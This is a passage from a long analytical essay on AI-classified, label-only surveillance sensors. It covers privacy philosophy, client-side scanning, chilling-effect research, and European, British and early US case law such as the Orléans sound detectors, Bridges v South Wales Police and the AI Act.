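Macnish also draws on a study by Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, who observed 25 British camera operators for 592 hours in 1995 and 1996. Teenagers made up less than 15 per cent of the population but 39 per cent of the people the operators chose to watch, and 65 per cent of those they watched for no obvious reason. Macnish warns that the data are old and come from only three control rooms. But it is often fair to compare a classifier with operators like these, or with the employee in Worcester who had up to 100 monitors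 to watch alone.

Macnish favours a mixture in which software finds suspicious behaviour and a person reviews it. He expects that, as software improves, the better version will be one in which the operator is "blinkered" and sees only the screens the software selects. A person who receives only labels is even more blinkered and cannot spot the software's biases. Macnish gives the example of software that recognises when Western travellers are walking together but not when others are. If a non-Western traveller left a bag with a friend, the software would report it as abandoned.

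### When a machine can act on what it finds

Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, answered Posner with a dilemma. If the machine understands the data, it breaches people's privacy just as a human reader would. Otherwise a person has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches their privacy. Müller thought that computers did not understand anything, so his case rested on the second possibility. He argued that computer searches produced many false positives and were useless until an investigator looked at the data.

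This argument doesn't cover everyone the microphone hears. If the system erases a quarrel between two neighbours and reports nothing, no person finishes the analysis. Müller says that privacy is violated only if someone understands the information. His dilemma shows that people lose privacy when a system flags them, but it doesn't show that everyone the system scans loses privacy.

AI has also reduced the need for a person to finish the analysis. Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, because somebody had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. AI can now summarise conversations and sort millions of them by topic. If a program reports that someone is planning to attend a protest, an official can act without reading the conversation, and the consequences for the protester are the same whether or not the program understood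 what was said.

Software can also act before any official is involved. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (ACLU, 2019) describes a camera from the British company Viseum that can detect a suspicious situation, then turn, zoom in and follow it. The ACLU fears a feedback loop in which cameras collect more and more data about people whom an algorithm flags as suspicious and less about those who appear to conform. It also imagines a system that has data on people's incomes and sends a guard when a well-dressed poor person enters an expensive jewellery shop. That person would be treated as a suspect even if no human had seen the video.

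A defender of machine screening can reply that the harm comes from what happens after classification, which the law can control. Müller quotes K. A. Taipale, generally a supporter of data mining, as saying that data mining should not automatically trigger law-enforcement consequences. Taipale (2004) also proposed separating knowledge of what people do from knowledge of who they are, and revealing identities selectively under audited rules. This reply is good for a detector of breaking glass but poor for a camera that labels people as Uyghur, because the police who order such a camera want to treat those people differently.

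### Power that nobody has used yet

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, residents lose some freedom if a vendor could start listening to them, even if it never does. They depend on the vendor's goodwill and may feel they have to keep it.

This objection is strongest against devices whose software someone can change. If a sealed sensor can report only breaking glass, nobody can use it to listen, so its owner's intentions hardly matter. But a sealed sensor that reports who enters a building would still give its operator considerable power over the people inside.

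American history gives reason to take that power seriously. Tokson recounts that between 1941 and the mid-1960s, the FBI recorded up to half a million conversations while targeting at least 13,500 organisations and individuals. It wiretapped Martin Luther King for years, then wrote to him anonymously, threatening to reveal his extramarital affairs unless he killed himself within 34 days. If the FBI had received only labels instead of recordings, a list of who visited King's hotel room, and when, might still have been enough to threaten him.

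### Where the label goes

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a way to judge these cases without first deciding whether a machine can intrude. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she defends contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. To judge a flow, she considers whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it flows.

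Under contextual integrity, it would usually be acceptable for a nurse to receive the label "Agitated, 03:10" about a patient, but not for a landlord to receive it about a tenant. Asking whether a person saw the raw data would miss this difference. On Mill Street, a report of breaking glass resembles a neighbour phoning the police, unlike a year of "raised voices, 22:40" reports to a housing office.

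The framework is less helpful when a device erases sound without reporting anything, because no information reaches anyone unless the classifier itself counts as a recipient. It also starts from people's existing expectations, which surveillance can change. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that even the most robust privacy laws increase people's exposure to surveillance. The "nicks" are intrusions that each seem too small to resist. If every lamp post has counted passers-by for ten years, few people will expect a street without sensors.

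The cost of paying guards once limited how far surveillance could spread. A guard post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or $175,200 at $20 an hour. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, points out that nobody wants to pay officers to watch places where almost nothing happens, but machines could soon do an equivalent job. The promise that nothing leaves the device can also allow surveillance in more places, such as school toilets.

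Whether new sensors make privacy worse depends on what they replace. A city improves its residents' privacy if it swaps 100 recording cameras for 100 people counters, but not if it keeps the cameras and adds 1,000 counters. Cheap sensors also make it practical to enforce rules that police usually ignore. In his summary of the ACLU report, Stanley warns of "oppressively extreme enforcement of petty rules". Better accuracy would only make that enforcement more complete. With a perfectly accurate litter detector, a city could fine someone for every dropped receipt.

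### Scanning people's own phones

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos on its customers' phones for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would calculate a perceptual hash of each photo and compare it with a list of hashes of illegal images. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays much the same when someone resizes the picture. Apple said it would look for nothing else, and customers could avoid the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud. After strong criticism, Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

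In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers (2021) argue against this technique, known as client-side scanning, which they call "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". Wiretapping usually starts with a suspect, but client-side scanning searches everyone's device without a warrant or suspicion. It can also reach files that their owner never meant to send. The researchers therefore think the law should treat it like wiretapping, even though little or no information leaves the phone when the scan finds nothing.

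Some critics of client-side scanning accept antivirus programs, which also inspect files, because those protect the phone's owner, whereas client-side scanning works against the owner. A policy change would be enough to expand the list of what the scan looks for beyond images of abuse, and a software update would be enough to extend it to text or speech. These critics note that Europol searches messages for about 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns. A scan like that on every phone would probably report many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

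The best reply comes from *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), which Ian Levy of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of the intelligence agency GCHQ wrote in a personal capacity. They begin with figures from 2021, when Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material and passed 20,038 to local police. That year, more than 6,500 people were arrested or attended voluntary interviews over offences related to child abuse, and more than 8,700 children were safeguarded. Levy and Robinson say they cannot show how many convictions resulted from individual reports, so the figures are better evidence of the size of the problem than of the benefit of scanning.

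One proposal is for child-protection groups around the world to agree on a single list of illegal images, with cryptographic proof that every phone uses that list and auditors who check it in private. This would make it much harder for a government to add a political cartoon to the list. This approach works less well for a neural network that recognises new images, because the network has no list of pictures for an auditor to inspect.

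Their other proposal is a language model that runs entirely on a child's phone and looks for signs that an adult is grooming the child. If it finds them, it warns the child and suggests reporting the conversation to a human moderator. No one else learns anything unless the child agrees. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds no matter who receives the alert. They are right that an update could redirect the alert and that a controlling parent might misuse the system. But as long as the warning stays on the phone, the system's intrusion on the child is much closer to a spelling checker's than to a wiretap's.

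Levy and Robinson also give a strong argument against sending the police only labels. They criticise systems that would tell officers a person is "probably involved in something dodgy" without providing any evidence. They write that such a tip would almost certainly not meet the threshold for surveillance or arrest, which are both highly intrusive.

Abelson and colleagues' argument applies more clearly to some label-only sensors than to others. They distinguish private spaces from public ones, so a sensor in Marta's hall resembles a scanner on her phone more than a microphone in the street does. However, Apple's customers could avoid the scan by changing a setting, while people walking under a lamp post do not have that option.

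### A camera around every neck

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a much more extreme system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He considers whether a future invention might make mass destruction easy, as if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to use it, he argues, civilisation might survive only if governments could stop people while they were still preparing.

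Bostrom's example is the "freedom tag", a device that everyone has to wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" sees the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. He suggests that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

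Bostrom neither recommends the tag nor judges whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. He does mention that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people more guarded and conventional.

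On Posner's view, the tag would invade the privacy only of people whose feeds an officer watched, but that could still be everyone. If the software wrongly flagged each of the world's 8.3 billion people once a year, officers would receive about 23 million false alerts a day. Reviewing each alert for five minutes would take roughly 237,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day, and a stranger would watch each wearer for five minutes a year. If one person in a million was a real threat and the software correctly flagged each of them once a year, about one alert in a million would be correct.

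Suppose instead that the tag classified everything locally and erased the recording. This would be a large improvement on Bostrom's version, because there would be no archive to search or steal. But if the tag still sent the flagged video, officers would watch the same 23 million scenes a day. If it sent only labels, they could not dismiss a false alert by watching the video, so they would have to question the wearer or send someone to the door.

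Local classification could also make the tag less effective. Abelson and colleagues warn that scanning on people's devices exposes the detection software to anyone who can extract it. A plotter could test a tag at home to learn which movements set it off. The classifier might even reveal something about the dangerous method, although in Bostrom's scenario that knowledge has already spread.

The objections about power would remain almost as strong. People would still have to wear the tag, and the government would still decide what counted as suspicious. A despot could suppress dissent without the recordings, using only a label such as "criticised the president". A tag that nobody could update after manufacture would reduce this danger, but it could not recognise weapons invented later.

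### How people behave when software is watching

Abelson and colleagues predict that scanning would have a chilling effect, meaning that people would avoid lawful speech for fear of the consequences. Schneier writes that people under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. Neither measured this, but other researchers have.

In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance began. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on how the drop is measured. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

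Most people must have known that an agent was unlikely to read their particular search, so these results suggest that automated collection can change behaviour. They do not show that classification alone would, because people also knew that an agent could look at what was collected. Interest in terrorism also varies with the news, which may explain part of the drop on Wikipedia.

In *Algorithmic versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance*, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) compared human and AI monitoring in four experiments with nearly 1,200 people in total. In one, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them and told them to try harder. More than 30 per cent of those monitored by the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7 per cent of those monitored by the assistant.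 In another, people imagined working in a call centre. They saw AI monitoring as a greater threat to their autonomy than human monitoring, but not when its purpose was to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast (2021), in *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge*, found the opposite preference. People were more willing to let software track their behaviour than to let humans do it, because they expected less negative judgement from software. These findings are consistent if people dislike being judged more than being observed, and they count against Posner's assumption that only the human reader matters. But the experiments concerned work, where people know what is monitoring them, whereas someone on Mill Street might not know that the microphone exists.

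People may also get used to monitoring they dislike. Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012), in *Long-Term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households for six months and logged their use of computers, phones and televisions. The residents took steps to protect their privacy but gradually got used to the surveillance, even when they opposed it. A lack of complaints after six months is therefore weak evidence of consent. People who had not volunteered might have adapted less easily.

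Attitudes to on-device scanning depend heavily on its target. *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use and Tax Evasion in Germany* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of a representative sample of Germans about scanning on phones and in the cloud. Most would accept scanning on phones to fight child abuse or terrorism, but support was significantly lower for less serious crimes. A city that asks residents about a gunshot detector therefore learns little about whether they would accept one that detects shouting. Among survey respondents who supported scanning, only 20 per cent said they were not worried about abuse of the system.

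*Change in Citizen's Attitude towards CCTV Installed in Public Places* (Hino and Hino, 2019) compared a web survey in Japan with one from 11 years earlier. Respondents had become less anxious about privacy, but a considerable share still opposed cameras that neighbours installed close to their homes. Respondents also expected cameras to prevent less crime than before, so growing confidence in cameras cannot explain the drop in anxiety.

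### Eleven cameras in Japan

In *Abuse Prevention of Street Camera Network by Browsing-History Disclosure*, Yusaku Fujii, who designed the auditing scheme VRAIO, and his colleagues argued that citizens would have to be convinced that a dense network of street cameras served only the public interest before they could really accept it. Their reason was that the cameras film passers-by whether they agree or not.

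Zorz reports that Fujii's current test has three conditions. People must say that they accept the cameras. Their reason must be that they have experienced no harm or have received a benefit. And they must not have changed their routes, the information they look for, what they say or whether they attend assemblies. Fujii considers people resigned if they say yes only because the cameras are unavoidable.

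In an earlier experiment, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave favourable opinions, but the experiment did not measure whether they behaved differently, so it cannot meet his third condition. The cameras were also far too few to follow people continuously, which the networks he has in mind would do.

Fujii now proposes to measure behaviour with anonymous surveys. He expects little avoidance if the authorities control the use of information properly, but says that this needs testing. Surveys may miss rare but important changes. Suppose that one resident in ten normally attends a demonstration each year, and that cameras deter a fifth of them. A researcher would need to question about 3,200 people before the cameras went up and another 3,200 afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance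 level. The trial area has too few households to supply either sample with one person from each.

The third condition should also require that people know about the sensors. Otherwise a hidden microphone would meet it, because people don't change their route to avoid a device they haven't noticed.

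## How European and British law treats it

A European regulator judging the Mill Street microphone would start with two definitions. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing is almost any operation on that data, including collecting, consulting and destroying it. A separate directive uses the same definitions for police work. Britain kept both sets of rules in its own law when it left the EU.

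A label-only system can lead to three disputes under these rules. The first is whether the device processes personal data in the moment before it erases the sound, and the second is whether the label it then sends is personal data. If the rules apply, the third is whether the operator can show that the system has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Manufacturers have good reason to argue that neither the sound nor the label is personal data, because then nobody would have to justify the system under data-protection law.

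### The microphones of Orléans

In October 2021, the French city of Orléans signed a contract with a local company, Sensivic, for a free one-year trial of sound detectors. The contract, Ville d'Orléans' *Convention visant à l’expérimentation des dispositifs Sensivic* (2021), states that "respect for privacy is guaranteed" and that the detectors record no sounds or conversations, sending only a notice that they have detected something abnormal.

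Other clauses in the contract are hard to reconcile with this guarantee. The contract describes the detectors as needing a link to a security system, preferably one with cameras. It lists cries of fear among the sounds to detect, names schools as possible sites, and sets the aim of learning more about abnormal human voices and "detectable emotions". It also calls the devices "recorders" and allows Sensivic to collect "sound signatures" from them at regular intervals for laboratory analysis, but doesn't explain what a signature contains.

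The Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024), which later heard the case, described how the detectors worked. Each had microphones sensitive to frequencies from 50 to 16,000 hertz, a range that includes speech. A small processor cut the sound into samples of about 10 milliseconds and compared them with target sounds such as breaking glass, explosions and cries. When it found a match, the nearest camera turned towards the source, and an operator in the city's security centre received a signal and could see who was there.

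In December 2021, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net sued the city and complained to CNIL, the French data-protection regulator. Inspectors found that the device had stronger privacy protections than the contract suggested. According to CNIL (2023), the detectors did not record sound or send it to the city or the company, and they kept no data for longer than 64 milliseconds, the time needed to anonymise a sample.

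CNIL still concluded that the system had processed personal data while the detectors were linked to the cameras, because the operator could connect a sound with a person on the screen. The link was also unlawful, since French law at the time let towns install surveillance cameras only without sound. CNIL held the city and Sensivic jointly responsible and sent each a formal reminder of its legal obligations.

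The city cut the link on 27 October 2022, but Sensivic kept the detectors running to improve its product. CNIL decided that the detectors on their own, as configured when it inspected them, did not process personal data. It warned that this finding might not hold if the configuration changed. It also told the city and the company that, given the risks to people's freedoms, only a specific law could properly regulate such devices.

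### A sixth of a word

At an ordinary speaking pace, a word lasts about 375 milliseconds, so 64 milliseconds of sound holds roughly a sixth of one. Software could estimate the pitch of a voice from that, but nobody could understand the words. This is the best argument for CNIL's view of the detectors considered on their own. The protection comes more from erasing each sample almost at once than from cutting the sound into samples, because the device never holds enough sound to make up a word.

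La Quadrature thinks CNIL got the law wrong. La Quadrature's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, argued in *Observations complémentaires* that the microphones collect voices before the device anonymises them, so anonymisation is one more operation on personal data, however little time it takes. According to his *Deuxièmes observations complémentaires* of January 2024, CNIL itself had told the city that the microphones were likely to pick up voices and conversations.

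In the same brief, he relied on a 2020 ruling about drones by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Paris police used software to blur the drones' pictures, but the court held that the police were still processing personal data. The legal adviser in that case pointed out that blurring changed the flow of images, not what the cameras captured. The adviser added that the police had wanted to blur the pictures because the drones could film identifiable people.

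The comparison with drones works only if the detector holds something that could identify a person. A video frame can show a recognisable face, but a sixth of a word probably can't identify a speaker. La Quadrature's argument looks right for most on-device classifiers but doubtful for Sensivic's. The breaking-glass detector described earlier keeps a full second of sound, enough for two or three words, and the camera in Graz holds a complete picture for 65 milliseconds. Their operators could not safely rely on CNIL's decision on Sensivic.

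The decision also does not cover a microphone used to send a patrol to an address without a camera, because the city said it no longer received any information from the detectors by the time they were working on their own.

La Quadrature thinks a patrol would make no difference. In *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance*, it argues that someone always has to find the source of an alert, so the technology always aims to identify people. That claim is too broad for a detector of breaking glass, because the officers may find only a broken window. It is more convincing for a detector of cries, since a cry normally comes from a person.

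### Faces and number plates deleted at once

German and British courts have ruled on systems that look for particular people or cars and immediately delete everyone else's data. In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered police cameras that checked the number plates of passing cars against a list of wanted vehicles. It held that the system did not interfere with the rights of drivers whose cars were not on the list, as long as it deleted their plate numbers immediately and without trace.

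In December 2018, in a case from Bavaria, the court changed its mind and held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the camera reads, even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate at once. The police deliberately include these drivers, because a search for a wanted car works only if it covers the other cars too. The court added that people in a free society should generally be able to travel without the state registering them at will or making them account for their honesty.

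This is close to the opposite of Posner's view that a computer's first sifting can't invade privacy. But the German court distinguished such checks from cases in which a system picks up data without targeting it, purely for technical reasons, and immediately discards it. A gunshot detector seems to handle conversations this way, since the police have no interest in them. A detector of distressed voices and a camera that sorts passers-by by ethnicity are more like a plate reader.

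A system that interferes with a right can still be legal if the state has a clear law and a good enough reason for it. The court considered the interference less serious when data was deleted immediately. Bavaria could continue to check plates for sufficiently important purposes, but it had until the end of 2019 to correct the parts of its law that went too far.

The leading British case is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, objected to police cameras that had probably scanned his face twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. The software turned each face into an embedding and compared it with those of people on a watchlist. If it found no match, it deleted the embedding almost instantly and no officer saw it. The force estimated that about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018 may have captured 500,000 faces.

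The High Court ruled in 2019 that taking biometric data from Bridges's face was enough to count as processing personal data and to engage his right to a private life, even though the system deleted the data quickly and no person saw it. The judges nevertheless found the system lawful.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal overturned a lower court's ruling and held that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had not adequately assessed the data-protection risks. It had also never tried to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the public sector equality duty required it to. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential.

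The equality duty could matter a great deal for label-only systems, because it applies to British public bodies whether or not they process personal data. A police force that bought a sealed gun detector with no recordings or identifiers would still have to consider whether the detector made more mistakes about Black people. Deleting the pictures could make this harder to check once the detector was in use.

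British and German courts also disagree about whether a small intrusion becomes more serious when it affects very many people. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not become weightier because others experienced it too. In Germany, the large number of drivers checked without having given any cause made the interference more serious. The British approach would be much more favourable to a city with 1,000 microphones, because it would count each passer-by's few milliseconds of audio separately.

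### Who can name the person behind a label

A label can be personal data even if it contains no name. "Person present, flat 6, 02:14" is personal data when the landlord holds it, because he knows that Marta lives there alone. It is less clear whether the label is personal data when someone else receives it without the flat number.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name, and only the board could match the codes to the names. Several people complained that the board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

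The court held that data without names is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data in its hands. But the board could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

Suppose a housing company sends a university the labels from all its flats, without addresses. The university might be free to study them without following the GDPR, but the company would still have to tell its tenants where the labels were going. If the researchers also had a work rota that let them pick out Marta's flat, the labels would probably become personal data for them too. The evidence on linkage suggests that researchers will often be able to make such a match when the records cover weeks or months.

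CNIL's decision about Orléans fits this approach, although it came two years earlier. The operator could link the label "cry" to a particular person because a camera showed who was there. The same label in a laboratory with no camera might not relate to any particular person.

One drawback is that a label's legal status depends on equipment elsewhere. If a city installs new cameras beside its gunshot detectors, the alerts may become personal data even though the detectors haven't changed, and an inspector who examined only the detectors would miss this.

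In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them.

The second sentence of that proposal could help vendors of label-only systems considerably. A vendor with no cameras or address records could argue that its labels were not personal data, even if it sold them to a police force that had both. In *EDPS v SRB*, by contrast, the court indicated that data is personal when it passes to someone who can reasonably identify the people concerned. The EU's data-protection authorities urged legislators in February 2026 not to adopt the new definition. The package was still under discussion in early 2026, when the campaign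 group La Quadrature du Net wrote its annual report, *Bilan moral et d'activités 2025* (2026).

Even where the GDPR applies, it does not require an operator to keep data about people just so they can ask to see it later. The man in the red coat could generally ask the police for the record that contains his name, but he could not demand the audio that led to that record if the microphone had already erased it.

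### Useful but not necessary

Orléans defended its trial of the detectors in court by arguing that they picked up vibrations rather than sounds, and that the contract did not require a link to the cameras. It also invoked the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid.

The court annulled the contract on 12 July 2024. It found from the contract, the council's resolution and public statements by the deputy mayor for security that linking the detectors to the cameras was the whole point of the trial. The system therefore processed personal data and needed a legal basis. The city's best candidate for one was the mayor's general power to keep order, but the court held that the detectors were not necessary for this purpose, even if they were useful.

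The distinction between useful and necessary could be a serious obstacle for other cities, because almost any sensor is sometimes useful to the police. But the court spent only part of one sentence on it, and did not explain what evidence would have shown that the detectors were necessary, or whether a faster response to shootings would have been enough. It also did not rule on detectors without cameras, because it was judging the contract as written. The judgment does not bind other French courts, and no appeal seems to have been reported.

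The judgment had little practical effect. The detectors had been linked to the cameras for almost a year, and the city had disconnected them more than 20 months before the ruling. The court ordered Orléans to pay La Quadrature €1,500 in costs but refused to order the city to erase any data, because the detectors had recorded nothing. Here the design did protect the people of Orléans, even though the system was unlawful.

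CNIL had already stopped a similar project. In 2019, Saint-Étienne planned to use microphones made by the company Serenicity to detect unusual noises in the street. CNIL objected that October that the system would listen continuously and indiscriminately in a public place, and that people might censor what they said or change how they moved around. Orléans still signed its contract two years later. La Quadrature du Net's complaint to CNIL, *Plainte concernant l’expérimentation à Orléans d’un dispositif de détection automatisée de sons* (2021), calls the two systems very similar.

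CNIL also rejected cameras that show only a green or red light. Some French tobacconists had begun using them to scan customers' faces and estimate whether each person was an adult. In July 2025, CNIL concluded that the cameras were neither necessary nor proportionate. They scanned everyone in view by default, including people who were obviously adults. Because age estimates can be wrong, tobacconists still had to check identity documents. CNIL also feared that such devices would get people used to having their faces analysed.

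A one-bit output therefore did not justify the tobacconists' cameras, because a shopkeeper can look at a customer and ask for an identity card. The argument is weaker against a gunshot detector, since nobody can keep watch on every corner all night. To show that its microphones were necessary, a city would do best to compare them with emergency calls, as New York's figures allow, and show how many victims the police reached sooner.

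In January 2024, Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined the city of Trento €50,000 over its part in EU-funded research projects and ordered it to delete the data. The projects used video from the city's street cameras and sound from microphones to develop software for detecting threats to public safety. Trento argued that it anonymised the data immediately after collecting it. The Garante found the methods inadequate because disguising faces and voices left other clues to people's identities, including what they said. It also found that the city had no legal basis for the processing.

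Sensivic's detectors in Orléans and Trento's microphones both supposedly anonymised sound immediately, with very different results. In Orléans a sixth of a word disappeared, whereas Trento's researchers needed recordings long enough to train and test their software. A regulator told that a system "anonymises immediately" has to find out what remains afterwards. CNIL could do so because its inspectors examined the installation.

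### Permission to film is not permission to analyse

Most cities that want to classify video already have permission for their cameras, but a French judgment from January 2025 suggests that they need separate permission for the classifier. Moirans, a small town near Grenoble, had approval from the prefect, the state's local representative, for a network of about 50 cameras. In 2019 it added Briefcam, a program that searches recorded video, without a formal decision.

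According to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025), police could use Briefcam to filter people by sex, height, type of clothing or colour, and to follow someone across several cameras by similarity of appearance. The software analysed recordings from 38 cameras, and the town used it mainly to investigate fly-tipping and damage to street furniture. It also helped the national gendarmerie, a police force, with its own inquiries.

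The court rejected the town's argument that it was not processing personal data because it had not activated face recognition. The video showed identifiable people, so the town was processing personal data whichever of the program's functions it used. Searching and comparing the pictures was also separate processing from filming and storing them. Because automated analysis can greatly increase how much information video yields, the town needed specific safeguards for that analysis. It had not set a clear purpose or limits on the area covered, the kinds of data or the duration, and it had not told the public.

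The program in Moirans worked on stored recordings, so the case does not settle how the law treats cameras that classify pictures and discard them. Its reasoning would still help residents challenge function creep. If a town activated a new classifier in its cameras by software update, they could argue that the old permission did not cover the new analysis. San Diego's residents had no comparable rule to rely on when detectives began using the streetlight cameras.

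But residents have to discover the change first. The case began with a resident of Moirans who lived on a cul-de-sac that two of the cameras filmed. He asked for the town's documents in 2020 and sued with La Quadrature in 2021, and the court ruled against the town three and a half years later.

### Labels that the AI Act restricts

The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data, but only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely. In guidelines from 2019, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave the example of a shop camera that estimates customers' age and sex to choose advertisements. If the camera creates no template that could identify a customer, the processing falls outside the special rules, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply. Cadillac Fairview's directories in Canada would have fallen under the special rules, because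 they created an embedding of each face.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by restricting what some systems may infer or do. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by characteristics such as race, religious belief, political opinion or sexual orientation. A camera that reported "Uyghur" would be an obvious target, and deleting the picture would not avoid the ban. The ban has an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement, and how much this allows the police to do will depend on how courts read it.

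Since the same date, police in the EU have generally been barred from using live remote biometric identification in public places. National law may permit it for specific purposes, such as finding an abducted person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. This normally requires prior authorisation from a court or another independent authority. Police would still need that authorisation to use a smart camera that compared passers-by with a watchlist, deleted the images of their faces and sent only a match alert. The act does not apply in Britain.

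Systems that infer emotions from biometric data are illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This could have been a problem for the Orléans trial if it had begun a few years later, because the contract named schools as possible sites and detectable emotions as a subject of study. Sensivic might have argued that detecting cries of fear fell under the safety exception, but it would have had a much harder time defending a sensor used to alert a head teacher to classrooms that sounded angry.

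A detector of breaking glass or gunshots uses no biometric data and falls under none of these bans. It might still count as "high-risk", a category with rules on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The category includes AI used to dispatch the police and other emergency services, or to decide which calls they answer first. It isn't clear whether it also includes a detector that only alerts a human dispatcher. If it does, the rules would be useful, because neither the GDPR nor the French judgments did much to make a city measure how many of its alerts were false.

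Most of the act's high-risk rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as dispatch until December 2027 at the latest.

### A French trial that keeps growing

France passed a specific law in 2023 to allow the Olympic trial. Under that law, an alert may only draw a person's attention to something, and cannot by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about an individual. These are sensible conditions for any label-only system because they restrict what the recipient does as well as what the software reports.

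They were meant to apply to a short trial that ended in March 2025. The government tried to extend it to 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill. In April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French legislation, struck out the extension on procedural grounds, because the amendment had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The government then obtained the same extension through a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics.

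In July 2026, the French Parliament adopted a broad law on public order, known as the RIPOST law, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). The law extends the trial to 2030, by which time it will have lasted about seven years. When the bill was in the upper house, the clause's title still referred to an experiment, as the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) shows.

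The new law also allows longer authorisations. According to La Quadrature du Net, the authorities could previously approve the software for only a few weeks at a time. Around buildings at particular risk, they can now approve it for three months and renew the approval for as long as the threat lasts. A minister decides which kinds of building qualify, but had not published the list by September 2026. La Quadrature, which opposes the law, predicts near-permanent use in some places and points out that officials have already found sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches.

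Supermarkets do not yet have the same permission. Many already use software that analyses shoppers' movements for signs of theft, although La Quadrature reports that the Conseil d'État and CNIL consider it illegal. A committee of both houses dropped an amendment to the RIPOST law that would have allowed the software. The Assemblée nationale has approved a separate bill that would let such systems flag predetermined events suggesting a risk of theft, subject to the GDPR and a notice to the public. The notice would inform shoppers of the analysis, but those with only one supermarket nearby could hardly avoid it.

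In France, the RIPOST law now lets the intelligence services run algorithms on the journeys that plate readers record. In Germany, by contrast, the state has to justify reading a plate even if it deletes the number immediately.

The French trial covers video only, so it does not supply the specific law that CNIL said street microphones would need.

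## How law in the United States, Canada and Australia treats it

In the 1980s, American courts developed a rule for something very like label-only sensing in cases about drug dogs and chemical tests. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If a police action doesn't count as a search, the amendment doesn't restrict it, so the police need neither a warrant nor a reason. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has generally treated police action as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

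### Tests that reveal only contraband

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents at a New York airport took a traveller's suitcases and had a trained dog sniff them. The Supreme Court said that the sniff was not a search, because it disclosed only whether the suitcases contained illegal drugs. (The traveller still won, because the agents had kept his bags for 90 minutes.)

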